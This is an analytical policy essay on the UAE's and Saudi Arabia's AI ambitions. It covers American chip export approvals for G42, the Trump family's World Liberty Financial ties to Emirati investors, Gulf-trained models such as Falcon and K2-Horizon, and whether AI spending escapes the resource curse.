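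An American company that wants to run its best model in Abu Dhabi has to put the weights on servers there. It can encrypt them, restrict which staff can reach them and use chips that keep data encrypted during processing. These measures work against ordinary hackers in any country. A government that controls the building, the power supply, the telecoms network and the visas of the staff is harder to defend against, because it has more time and more ways to attack a machine than a hacker on another continent.

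A Just Security article warns that the United States now has less visibility and legal authority over this risk. The repeal of the separate control on weights supports that concern, but a developer may still choose to keep its strongest model at home and serve Gulf customers with an older or smaller one, though this would mean some delay for users. The developer would also have a strong commercial reason to protect a model that cost billions to train.

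Still, a developer bears its own losses from a theft but little of the harm to everyone else if a hostile state obtains a dangerous model. It might therefore accept a risk that is reasonable for its shareholders but too high for the United States. Al Otaiba says the UAE protects advanced technology through a "Regulated Technology Environment" with active oversight by both governments. Public descriptions of this arrangement are too general to show whether it would protect model weights from the host government itself.

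### The American side of the bargain

Just Security objects that the UAE made no new security commitments in return for its upgrade, and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. BIS's stated reasons do not contradict this, because most of the benefits the bureau cites were already in place or promised. The United States rewarded past conduct, which gives it less control over future behaviour than setting conditions would.

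Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners. That would give American courts and regulators far more power over G42 than any chip licence gave them. Abu Dhabi would have given up part of its national AI champion in exchange for chips, and the charge that Washington got little would look much weaker.

On 19 August 2026 two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick what had changed in the UAE's conduct to justify the upgrade, and whether the State, Energy and Defense departments had agreed to it. In their letter, published by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026), they also requested the text of any agreements on diversion. Without that text, outsiders can't tell whether secret conditions replaced the licence terms. The lawmakers also asked whether Lutnick had ever discussed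 export rules for the UAE with the president's family or its cryptocurrency company.

### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Donald Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now the president's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, an investment company tied to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump signed the deal, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026). The Senate Democrats, relying on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, say at least $187 million of the initial payments went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs.

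The sale connected the families to the buyer of the chips as well as to a foreign official. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, and Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

In a second deal within months, MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, used World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, and Bloomberg estimated that about $30 million of that would go to the Trump family.

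| Date | World Liberty and the UAE | American chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | sale of the 49% stake | |
| 1 May 2025 | announcement that MGX will pay Binance in USD1 | |
| mid-May 2025 | | AI framework with the UAE and reported quota of 500,000 chips a year |
| 19 November 2025 | | approval for G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s |
| 31 January 2026 | the Wall Street Journal reveals the stake | |
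| 10 July 2026 | | licence-free access for G42 |

World Liberty says it follows all American laws. In November 2026 President Trump confirmed that he co-owns the company but said he knew nothing about its Emirati investors. Kessler testified in July that he had not discussed export rules for the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. He did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had, so House members put the question to Lutnick in their letter.

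The Senate staff report lists ten government actions that benefited the UAE after the sale and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. It draws mostly on press reports, and its examples vary in strength. The repeal of the Diffusion Rule is weak evidence because it removed chip limits for about 120 countries. The November 2025 approval is not much stronger, because Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same allocation on the same day. G42 had also waited ten months after the sale for the approval. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company was still publicly arguing that it could be trusted to own American chips.

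The July 2026 upgrade is harder to explain away, because it benefited the UAE alone and named G42. But by then the UAE had supported the United States in a war, which many administrations would consider reason enough. Just Security suggests that the family's financial ties "may also have helped". The public record of who received money and when establishes a serious conflict of interest, but it does not show that anyone traded chips for the investment.

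More evidence may emerge in court. *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026), a newsletter critical of World Liberty, reports that the company's lawyers disclosed in August 2026 that its ownership ran through two investment vehicles to the UAE. They did so to argue that a federal court had no jurisdiction over a suit by the crypto investor Justin Sun. In October a shareholder in Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, sued Trump and World Liberty over the Emirati deals. *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the suit alleges violations of the Constitution.

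Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control in Congress in January 2027. Oversight Democrats (2026) have already demanded that Donald Trump Jr. preserve his records on World Liberty, although their letter does not mention the UAE. Jamie Raskin, the incoming chair of the House Judiciary Committee, is separately investigating Trump Jr.'s investment firm (Swenson 2026, *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm*). Trump Jr. and the firm deny wrongdoing.

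### Who depends on whom

If Washington stopped all chip exports tomorrow, Gulf data centres would keep working for a while, but hardware failures would gradually reduce their capacity. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would have about 3,200 such faults a year. A restart fixes many of them, but some chips need replacing, and an operator without new supplies would have to take working parts from other machines.

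Software would decline more slowly. Nvidia's existing programs would keep running, but the operator might lose security patches, technical support and the updates that new models need. The bigger loss would be the next generation of chips. A data centre that was impressive in 2026 could still run government services in 2030, but it probably could not compete at the frontier. A cut-off would therefore hurt the Gulf's ambition to build leading models much sooner than it would hurt ordinary use of AI.

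The United States also needs things from the Gulf. American forces use bases in the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, and needed the UAE's help during the Iran war. AI companies want Gulf capital, and OpenAI depends on it more than Anthropic does. The American defence industry has an Emirati connection through GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer built up with money from Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. The embassy says the company has made some of America's most classified microchips for over 15 years.

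These dependencies are uneven. Abu Dhabi could refuse to join OpenAI's next funding round with little harm to itself, but other investors could replace much of the money. It could do far more damage by restricting American bases, but that would weaken its own defence while Iran was still a threat. In an extreme dispute, Washington could also freeze the UAE's investments in the United States, which BIS values at over $1 trillion.

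The United States has more leverage on AI itself. No other supplier can yet offer the same chips in the same quantities, and the UAE will need new ones every few years. But using this leverage would also hurt the United States, because a ban would disrupt American companies' data centres in Abu Dhabi and anger a military partner. As more American companies build there, more of them will lobby against a cut-off. The deals therefore probably strengthen American influence over the UAE's choice of technology but make it harder for Washington to act on any single breach.

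Al Otaiba's promise not to diversify is also less absolute in practice. Just Security cites MGX's data-centre venture with the French developer Mistral and Saudi Aramco's investment in the French quantum-computing company Pasqal as signs that Gulf investors want options outside the American and Chinese systems. These projects can't replace Nvidia, which also supplies Mistral, but they give Gulf governments other sources of models and expertise.

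Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for the UAE's terms. Before agreeing, Washington could demand published security rules, independent inspections and protection for model weights. If it grants the same access without these conditions, it will find it harder to insist on them when G42's approval comes up for renewal in April 2027.

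## Have the Gulf states built AI capability of their own?

A Gulf state has AI capability of its own to the extent that it could still train a competitive model, run it, improve it and keep the people who know how to do so if every foreign partner left. A state can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, any country with a few good servers can run a downloaded model for years without having anyone who could train the next one.

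Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat independence in AI as a matter of degree. The two researchers, who work for the consultancy Accenture, divide it into control over data, compute, models and norms, by which they mean local languages and values. In their formula, a country's control over models is

M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, up to a maximum of 1.

Here *x* is spending on models and *a* is how productive that spending is. *D* and *C* are the country's data and compute capacities, each from 0 to 1, and *θ* is how strongly each increases the value of the other. Because *D* and *C* are multiplied, a country short of one gets little from the other. If *θ* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.8, the last term adds only 0.08 when *C* is 0.2, but 0.32 when *C* is 0.8. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, which had money and Arabic data well before they had many advanced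 chips.

Singh and Sengupta also warn that a country can keep its data at home and still depend on a foreign cloud service or on a foreign model that its own model is built on. Gulf developers have trained some models from scratch, which means starting with random numbers and teaching the model everything. They have also taken other developers' finished models and continued training them, which is much cheaper.

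### Falcon, Jais and ALLaM

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body, makes the Falcon models. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, then the largest openly available model. It has 180 billion parameters (individual weights) and performed roughly as well as Google's PaLM 2, though worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. TII trained it from scratch but used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, so it could not have repeated the work if Amazon had refused access.

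Jais, an Arabic and English model, also dates from 2023. G42's subsidiary Inception built it with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the American chip company Cerebras. The first version had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 395 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Less than a third were Arabic, because good Arabic text is scarce online. The partners built a 70-billion-parameter version on Meta's Llama 2 in 2024, but they trained Jais 2, dated December 2025, from scratch, as they had the first version.

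The Saudi Data and AI Authority built Saudi Arabia's ALLaM models and assembled their Arabic data with more than 400 experts and 160 government organisations. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), the authority trained some versions from scratch and started others from Llama 2. In *ALLaM* (2024), the 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch scored 69.2% on an Arabic exam covering many subjects, ahead of the Llama-based versions with 7 billion (66.9%) and 13 billion (68.1%) parameters. Only the 70-billion Llama-based version did better, at 75.9%. The Saudi team could therefore train a good small model without a foreign base model, but its best model that year relied on one.

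Humain later adopted a 34-billion-parameter ALLaM for its chatbot. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) gave it 23 prompts, five times each, and had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic grade the answers. Nacar judged it robust and ready for real use. But the study tested no other model, so it doesn't show whether a Saudi user would be better off with ChatGPT.

A common rule of thumb puts the calculation needed for training at six operations for each token and each parameter the model uses to process it. It gives these rough totals:

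| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B | August 2023 | 13bn | 0.4tn | 3 × 10²² |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180bn | 3.5tn | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| ALLaM 7B, from scratch | 2024 | 7bn | 5.2tn | 2 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 3 7B | December 2024 | 7bn | 14tn | 6 × 10²³ |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70bn | 12tn | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 375B | September 2026 | 375bn (23bn in use at once) | 17tn | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

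Abu Dhabi's 2026 flagship model took fewer operations to train than its 2023 flagship. The newer model is much better because developers now get far more out of each operation, but its training used only about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the repealed American control on model weights would have started to apply.

### K2-Horizon and its rivals

K2-Horizon is the best evidence that a Gulf state can train a strong model. It comes from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, which the university founded in May 2025 and which works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*. (The K2 models have no connection with the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot, one of which is also called K2.)

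The K2 line became less dependent on foreign models within a year. For *K2-Think* (2025), the university's researchers further trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba to reason at length. Three months later, the institute trained its own 70-billion-parameter model from scratch. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that this model beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and came close to the larger Qwen3-235B. The result was respectable, though Qwen2.5-72B was already more than a year old.

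The institute released K2-Horizon, a set of six models, on 3 September 2026, as Reuters reported in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). The largest model has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for each token, because it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a small part of the network.

Training at this scale often goes wrong, and the team's paper, *K2-Horizon* (2026), is unusually frank about the failures. The main danger was a sudden jump in the model's error rate. The engineers usually restarted from the latest saved copy, but 40 times they had to go further back. One failure kept recurring at almost exactly the same step until they went back 3,500 steps. They also found that the training data mixture that worked best in small trials would probably be the worst of three at a larger size.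 At least some of the people with this experience, which a state can't get through a chip licence, work in Abu Dhabi.

The results are good for an open model, one that anyone can download. The team compared its largest model with four large open rivals and three closed ones.

| Test (higher is better) | K2-Horizon 375B | Best of four large open rivals | Best of three closed models | Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B |
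|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks using several programs (Toolathlon) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 | not given |
| Customer service at a bank (τ³-Banking) | 34.0 | 34.6 | 37.3 | 48.0 |
| Work at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Expert questions without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 33.9 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 87.3 | 92.9 | 91.1 | 90.5 |
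| Research physics (CritPt) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 22.9 | 5.4 |

K2-Horizon does best at tasks that use tools and worst at hard science. It is smaller than all four open rivals, which makes its scores more impressive.

The results in the last column are less favorable. *K2-Horizon* compares Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which has only 27 billion parameters, with the Abu Dhabi team's own 32-billion-parameter model rather than its flagship. On the nine measures the paper gives for both Qwen3.8 and the flagship, Qwen3.8 scores better on six. It ran at a higher reasoning setting, which may account for some of the difference, but the result is still awkward for a flagship nearly fourteen times its size.

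By the time the paper came out in November, OpenAI and Anthropic also had stronger models than the three closed ones. The team included some of these in another test, in which models had to find 717 known mistakes in 200 mathematics papers. K2-Horizon found 35.7% of them. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 found 53.8%, and the best open model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, found 51.5%. GPT-6 Astra had an advantage because it reported far more suspected mistakes per paper and false alarms did not lower its score. Even so, Abu Dhabi's model did much worse on this test than the best Chinese open models and the American leaders.

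Outside testing confirms that MBZUAI's models have improved quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon 375B a score of 47 on its general index, 30 points higher than the model's predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

### What K2-Horizon takes from foreign developers

Some of that improvement came from training on the output of other companies' models. About 10 trillion tokens in the training collection are synthetic, meaning another model wrote them. The team used OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3 to write hundreds of millions of worked solutions, dialogues and essays. It also used large public collections from Nvidia, much of which are synthetic too. Most of the examples in the last stage of training came from two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

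"Trained from scratch" is still accurate, because K2-Horizon started from random numbers and the team chose its design and data. In part of the training, the team also went beyond imitation by having copies of the large model practise in five areas, such as search and scientific reasoning, and rewarding them when a checker found that they had succeeded. But the starting point for that practice depended heavily on foreign models. The team kept most of the synthetic text without checking it, on the theory that a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful words.

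The institute could still use these teacher models after a break with Washington, because their weights are public and it can keep its copies. It would lose access to future ones only if American and Chinese companies all stopped releasing open models. Abu Dhabi is therefore less vulnerable to a cancelled contract than to other companies deciding to stop releasing their models, which it cannot control.

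The dependence on chips is firmer, although K2-Horizon, which was trained on Nvidia H200s, needed surprisingly few. If each chip did 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 2,000 of them could train the largest model in about seven weeks. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, that would cost around $7 million, and training all six models would cost about $26 million. These estimates leave out failed attempts, generating the synthetic text, and staff. Even several times $26 million would be a small fraction of the $3 billion Humain paid for its stake in xAI.

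Abu Dhabi could therefore probably repeat this work without new chips, using hardware it already controls, as long as the machines were in the country. A cluster in California would be no help in a dispute with the United States. Abu Dhabi would still fall behind as rivals moved to newer chips.

Running the model is easier. The full weights are 758 gigabytes, and a single server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so one machine can hold them. *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) reports that the smallest version can run on a watch. The licence lets anyone use and change the models, so no foreign company can switch them off.

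"Fully open" means that the institute publishes its data, code and intermediate versions as well as the finished weights. Cornelißen found the promised training data still missing the day after the release, but the November paper links to 21.6 terabytes of it, along with 380 saved stages of training. If the institute lost half its staff, their successors would have an excellent record to work from. Competitors can use the same record, so the only parts of this capability that belong to Abu Dhabi alone are its people and its machines.

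### Who does the work

According to a workforce report cited by Just Security, only about 15% of the AI specialists in the UAE were educated there. Israel's share is above 90% and America's is almost 70%, while Saudi Arabia and Singapore each educated more than half of theirs.

The 15% is only a rough guide to how many people might leave. It excludes Emiratis who studied abroad and came home, who are probably the least likely to leave, and presumably includes foreigners who studied at MBZUAI and could easily take jobs abroad. It also doesn't measure skill. Saudi Arabia has more than three times the UAE's share of home-educated talent, but Abu Dhabi has published stronger models.

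The figure does show that Abu Dhabi hired most of its expertise, which was the quickest way to begin. The university did the same when it hired its president, Eric Xing, who made his career at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. MBZUAI has taught students only since 2021, so it could not yet have trained most of a national workforce. Its contribution to lasting capability will depend on how many graduates are still working in the UAE five or ten years after they finish, and above all on how many of them have helped to train a large model.

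Just Security expects the war to hurt both recruitment and retention, and points to Israel, where many technology workers have tried to move abroad. Israel could partly replace them with people it had trained at home, which the UAE mostly cannot do. The reasoning is sensible, but it relies on the comparison with Israel, not on a count of researchers leaving Abu Dhabi. The institute released K2-Horizon six months into the war, so its team was evidently still working, though much of the work may have been done before the fighting and some of the staff were in California and France.

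Those foreign offices let the institute hire people who would never move to the Gulf, particularly now. But researchers in Silicon Valley can change employers without moving, and American law applies to their work there. If relations with Washington broke down, Abu Dhabi could lose that part of the team at once.

The talent shortage also began before the war. In documents up to January 2025, Albous and colleagues found that a lack of talent was a common problem across the six Gulf states. Buying more chips does not solve it and may make it worse for a while, because data centres and government projects compete for the same engineers.

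### From training models to selling services

TII has changed course most visibly. Three years after Falcon 180B, its newest language model is Falcon-Emirati, which has 7 billion parameters and specialises in the UAE's dialect and culture, according to Aletihad. Alsuwaidi (2026) presented it in *Falcon-Emirati* on 6 October, and Al Bayan reported that TII launched three models together. Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru (2026) then described a speech recognition system in *Introducing Falcon ASR*.

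These models have a narrower purpose than the earlier ones, which competed directly with foreign models of similar size. In *PoETa v2* (2025), for example, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon 3 scored 58.5 on a set of Portuguese tests, against 53.5 for Meta's slightly larger Llama 3.1. Three defence AI start-ups have also grown out of TII's research, and they showed their products at an arms fair in Paris in June, according to TradeArabia's *Three Abu Dhabi defence AI startups debut at Eurosatory Paris* (2026).

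Just Security describes the same shift across the region. Saudi Aramco is working with IBM on AI for industry, and G42 is working with the Spanish bank Santander on banking tools. Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over new models even before the war. In April 2026 the UAE government set a target of using agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

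G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also wants to sell AI services abroad. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* notes that G42's announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus gave no forecast of export revenue and named no overseas customers. Xiao makes a similar claim to Al Otaiba's, saying Abu Dhabi could reach about half the world's population, but this figure counts people within range of the network rather than customers.

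OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE. When a company in Mumbai pays for a ChatGPT answer produced on a server in Abu Dhabi, the UAE exports electricity and computing time, while OpenAI sells the use of its model. G42 can make good money from that, but the business would end if OpenAI left. A service built on K2-Horizon would continue without OpenAI, but it would have to persuade customers to choose a weaker model. It would probably do best where price, privacy or local control matters more than quality.

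This can be read as sensible specialisation. Foreign companies have little reason to perfect a model for the Emirati dialect, which perhaps a million people speak, so public money makes more difference there than in a race with OpenAI. Singh and Sengupta make a similar case in general terms, advising governments to divide spending among data, compute, models and norms so that the last dollar does equal good in each, and to stay open to foreign technology within limits. Most of the economic benefit of AI should also come from using it widely, and a hospital or an oil company can benefit from a model regardless of who trained it.

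The turn to applications can also be read as a retreat from the frontier. Just Security suggests that it may have followed from the region's trouble in getting advanced AI, in which case the talk of practical uses presents a constraint as a choice. A retreat would also be hard to reverse. Engineers who know how to rescue a failing training run will leave if there are no more runs to work on, and building applications on someone else's model doesn't train replacements.

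Saudi Arabia seems to be retreating from building its own models. The 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM came out in 2025, and since then the kingdom's ambitions have focused on data centres and foreign partners. Abu Dhabi seems to have divided the work among three organisations. TII has specialised, G42 sells services, and MBZUAI still trains general models from scratch, with better results each year.

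Access to chips offers a test of the two readings. At the price assumed above, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $280 million in computing, which Abu Dhabi can easily afford, although the experiments around it could cost several times more. G42's 2025 chip allocation would be enough for the run, and G42 can buy more chips without a licence until April. If a shortage of chips held Abu Dhabi back, one of its developers should attempt a run of that size soon after the first 200 megawatts start up. If G42 rents nearly all of the new capacity to American companies while MBZUAI still uses a few thousand chips, lack of access will no longer be a good explanation.

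## Does buying into AI escape the resource curse?

Abu Dhabi hired most of its AI expertise from abroad, and oil states struggled to develop skills at home long before AI. This difficulty fits what economists call the resource curse, the claim that resource wealth tends to harm a country's growth, institutions or politics. Gulf governments expect AI to make them less dependent on oil. Whether it also frees them from the curse depends on what causes the curse, which researchers disagree about.

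### How a resource can do harm

Dutch disease is named after the Netherlands, where manufacturers struggled after the country began exporting natural gas. *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982) describes an economy with three sectors. Energy and manufactured goods sell at world prices, while services such as haircuts and building work sell only at home. An energy boom squeezes manufacturers in two ways. Energy companies bid workers away from them (the resource movement effect), and people spend their new income on services, which pushes up service prices and wages (the spending effect).

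Suppose a factory sells a product abroad for $100, paying $70 in wages and $20 for materials. If the boom raises wages by 20%, its $10 profit becomes a $4 loss. A restaurant can raise its prices to cover the higher wages, but if the factory did the same, its foreign buyers would go elsewhere.

Oil production needs few workers, so most of the damage in an oil state should come from spending the revenue. Corden and Neary thought this had happened in Britain. They added that the booming industry need not be a mine or an oil field, so their reasoning could also apply to data centres.

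In Corden and Neary's model, the country as a whole still gets richer, and in versions where capital can also move between sectors, manufacturing does not always shrink. *Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary* criticises their assumptions as too restrictive to fit real commodity cycles. The model also does not fit the Gulf well because employers there can recruit huge numbers of foreign workers, which holds down private-sector wages.

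A shrinking factory sector matters most if people learn things in factories that they would not learn elsewhere. Sachs and Warner (1997), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, relied partly on this idea to explain why resource exporters had grown slowly. They compared countries' growth between 1970 and 1990 with their 1970 exports of farm products, minerals and fuels as a share of GDP. In their simplest comparison, a country whose share was 16 percentage points higher grew 1.51 points a year more slowly, and their lowest estimate was 0.62 points. Over 20 years, those gaps would leave a country's output 26% or 12% lower.

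Sachs and Warner also offered an explanation based on schooling, which fits AI better than the one about factories. It assumes that education raises earnings only in manufacturing and that teachers pass on more skill than they have themselves. In a resource-rich country, young people can earn well in shops and offices without much education, so few study and the next generation has few good teachers. A country trying to produce AI researchers has a similar problem, since it needs experienced researchers to train them.

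Price swings are another suspected cause of the resource curse. A government that expects $100 oil may start projects it can't finish at $50, and private investors may put off decisions until they know which price will last. Sachs and Warner described this argument but found no significant effect when they tested a measure of price swings.

The political version of the curse begins with the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy, who introduced the idea of the rentier state in 1970. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave it four features:

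- Rent makes up most of the economy's income.
- The rent comes from abroad.
- Only a few people produce it.
- The government receives most of it.

The Arab oil states of the time fitted this description well. Oil supplied over 90% of their budget revenue, and no more than 2% to 3% of their workers produced and distributed it. Beblawi argued that such a state hardly needs taxes, so its citizens demand less say in government. He also thought that rent breaks the link between work and reward, because people do better by getting close to the state than by producing something. Istituto Affari Internazionali's *The Rentier State*, the book in which his essay first appeared, proposes building stronger productive industries that can fund more of the state's spending.

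A country can own shares and still be a rentier economy. Beblawi's best example is Kuwait's unofficial stock exchange, the Souk al-Manakh, where speculators bought shares with post-dated cheques at premiums of 50% to 200% a year. After the exchange crashed in 1982, the government compensated "small" investors, including people with claims of up to $6.75 million.

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), thought that resources do harm only where institutions are weak. In their model, entrepreneurs choose between producing goods and "grabbing", which means spending their time getting hold of the rent. The quality of institutions, λ, is the share of the rent that a producer gets for each dollar that a grabber gets. Everyone chooses production if λ is at least

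λ* = R / (R + P),

where *R* is the total resource rent and *P* is the profit the country's entrepreneurs would make if all of them produced. If rent is $60 billion and potential profit is $40 billion, λ has to be at least 0.6. If potential profit rises to $140 billion, 0.3 is enough. A country with strong industries can therefore get by with worse institutions, while a bigger oil boom demands better ones. Below the threshold, extra rent tempts so many entrepreneurs away from production that national income falls.

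They tested the idea on 42 resource exporters. In the half with weaker institutions, a country whose resource exports were 10 percentage points higher as a share of GDP grew about 0.85 percentage points a year more slowly. In the half with better institutions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. A related article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006), warns of a "double resource curse" if the resource also makes bad institutions worse.

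### Doubts about the evidence

Neither statistical test included the Gulf. Sachs and Warner left out Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman because the data for them were incomplete. They believed including these countries would have strengthened their result, since even Oman, the fastest-growing of the excluded countries they gave figures for, grew only 0.69% a year. But they generally measured output per person of working age, which can stagnate when a country takes in many low-paid migrants, even if its own citizens are getting richer. Mehlum and colleagues call Saudi Arabia a growth loser in their introduction, but their sample of 42 countries includes no Gulf state.

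Maloney, in *Open Questions about the Link Between Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, asked whether Sachs and Warner's result depended on the years they chose or on factors they left out. In *The curse of natural resources* (2001), Sachs and Warner had already looked at some of those factors and found little direct evidence that geography or climate explained the result.

In 2008, Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte pointed out that exports as a share of GDP measure dependence on a resource, not how much of it a country has. If two countries each export $20 billion of oil, the share is 50% for one with a GDP of $40 billion and 10% for one with a GDP of $200 billion. The first may depend on oil because something else ruined its economy. When they instead used the estimated value of resources in the ground, they found that abundance was associated with faster growth and better institutions.

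Frederick van der Ploeg and Steven Poelhekke replied in 2010 that these estimates had a similar flaw, because the World Bank had calculated them from the rents countries were already earning. In their own tests, resources harmed economies mainly by making them more volatile. This supports the argument about price swings more strongly than Sachs and Warner's findings did.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that resource wealth makes governments more authoritarian. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for this to happen as resource income rose. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that foreign companies had kept much of the oil rent before the nationalisations of the 1970s, so data from the early decades could not show what happens when a government receives it. When they analysed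 the later period separately, they found that oil held back democracy.

Kuwait offers evidence both for and against the claim that dependence on oil makes states more autocratic. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2008 that Kuwait's politics did not fit this prediction, even though the country was growing more dependent on oil. In May 2024, however, the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

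*Oil rent, the Rentier State/Resource Curse Narrative and the GCC Countries* objects to the whole rentier-state and resource-curse approach as unhistorical. It argues that an oil state is a landlord charging what it can for national property, and that there is nothing improper about this. That is a fair answer to the moral tone of some rentier theory, but it doesn't address the practical problem of what future generations will live on.

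### Hartwick's rule

In 1977 the Canadian economist John Hartwick proposed an answer to that problem. If a country invests all the rent from an exhaustible resource in other kinds of capital, its consumption need not fall as the resource runs out. The rule assumes that other capital can replace the resource. It applies to net wealth, so a country has to subtract any debt it took on to buy assets, and it has to make up for wear on its machines.

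If a state earns $10 billion in oil rent this year, its oil wealth falls by about that much. The table shows what the state might have instead.

| Use of the $10bn | What the state gains | Does it satisfy the rule? | New skill at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | nothing lasting | no | none |
| Shares in foreign AI companies | $10bn of shares | yes, at the purchase price | none |
| Subsidies, while it borrows $10bn to buy the shares | $10bn of shares and $10bn of debt | no | none |
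| Data centre at home | $10bn of buildings and chips | only if the state keeps replacing the chips | a little |
| Training researchers | their extra output over a career | only if that output is worth $10bn | a lot, while they stay |

A state that buys foreign shares can fully satisfy Hartwick's rule. If it held $10 billion in shares and earned 5%, it could spend $500 million a year indefinitely, even if none of its citizens learned to train a model. This may be a good outcome for a small country, just as a pensioner can live on a pension fund without understanding the companies in it. But the shares replace the oil income without replacing the oil industry, so a government that also wants skilled jobs for its citizens has to pay for those separately.

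The data centre is a weaker investment by this standard. If chips and related equipment again make up 60% of the cost, replacing them every five years costs $1.2 billion a year, on top of whatever the state must invest from next year's oil revenue.

### What follows for AI spending

Foreign shares should cause almost no Dutch disease, because the money never enters the domestic economy. Construction at home could cause more. A gigawatt costs $40 billion, and while perhaps $24 billion of that goes abroad for chips and related equipment, much of the other $16 billion pays local contractors, electricians and engineers. If the theory is right, this spending should make such workers scarcer and more expensive for other local employers. Phenomenal World reports that the Gulf's AI champions are short of skilled workers despite offering huge salaries, though a worldwide shortage would produce the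 same result.

Income from AI can smooth a state's total income only if it doesn't rise and fall in step with income from oil. Suppose each supplies half of the total and typically strays 30% from its average. The total then typically strays by about 21% if the two move independently, but still by 30% if they move together.

When the war of 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz, it stopped Qatar's gas exports but did not affect the country's shares in Californian companies. Data centres in the Gulf gave no such protection, because the war also damaged Amazon's sites there. A state worried about its dependence on the strait should therefore prefer foreign shares to data centres at home. But the value of those shares can swing too, as Anthropic's did in its first weeks on the stock market.

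Neither purchase does much to change the rentier state, because the government can collect the income without its citizens working or paying tax. Taxation has probably done more than AI to change this in Saudi Arabia, which introduced value-added tax in 2018 and tripled the rate to 15% two years later. Taxes now bring in about a third of the government's revenue, whereas oil supplied over 90% of Arab oil states' budgets when Beblawi wrote. So far, the government has raised these taxes without giving Saudis an elected parliament.

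Mehlum and colleagues' argument leads to the most pessimistic forecast. If a well-connected family can make more by brokering an AI contract than by building an AI company, able people will become brokers, just as they would in any other industry. MGX's outside investors might impose some discipline because they want returns, but they have no say over contracts the state awards at home.

### The UAE and Kuwait

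Both countries have large oil incomes and funds, but only the UAE has moved quickly on AI. Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret (2025), in *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape*, studied 62 public documents and interviewed 39 people about AI in public services. They concluded that each government's rules, not its wealth, explained the difference.

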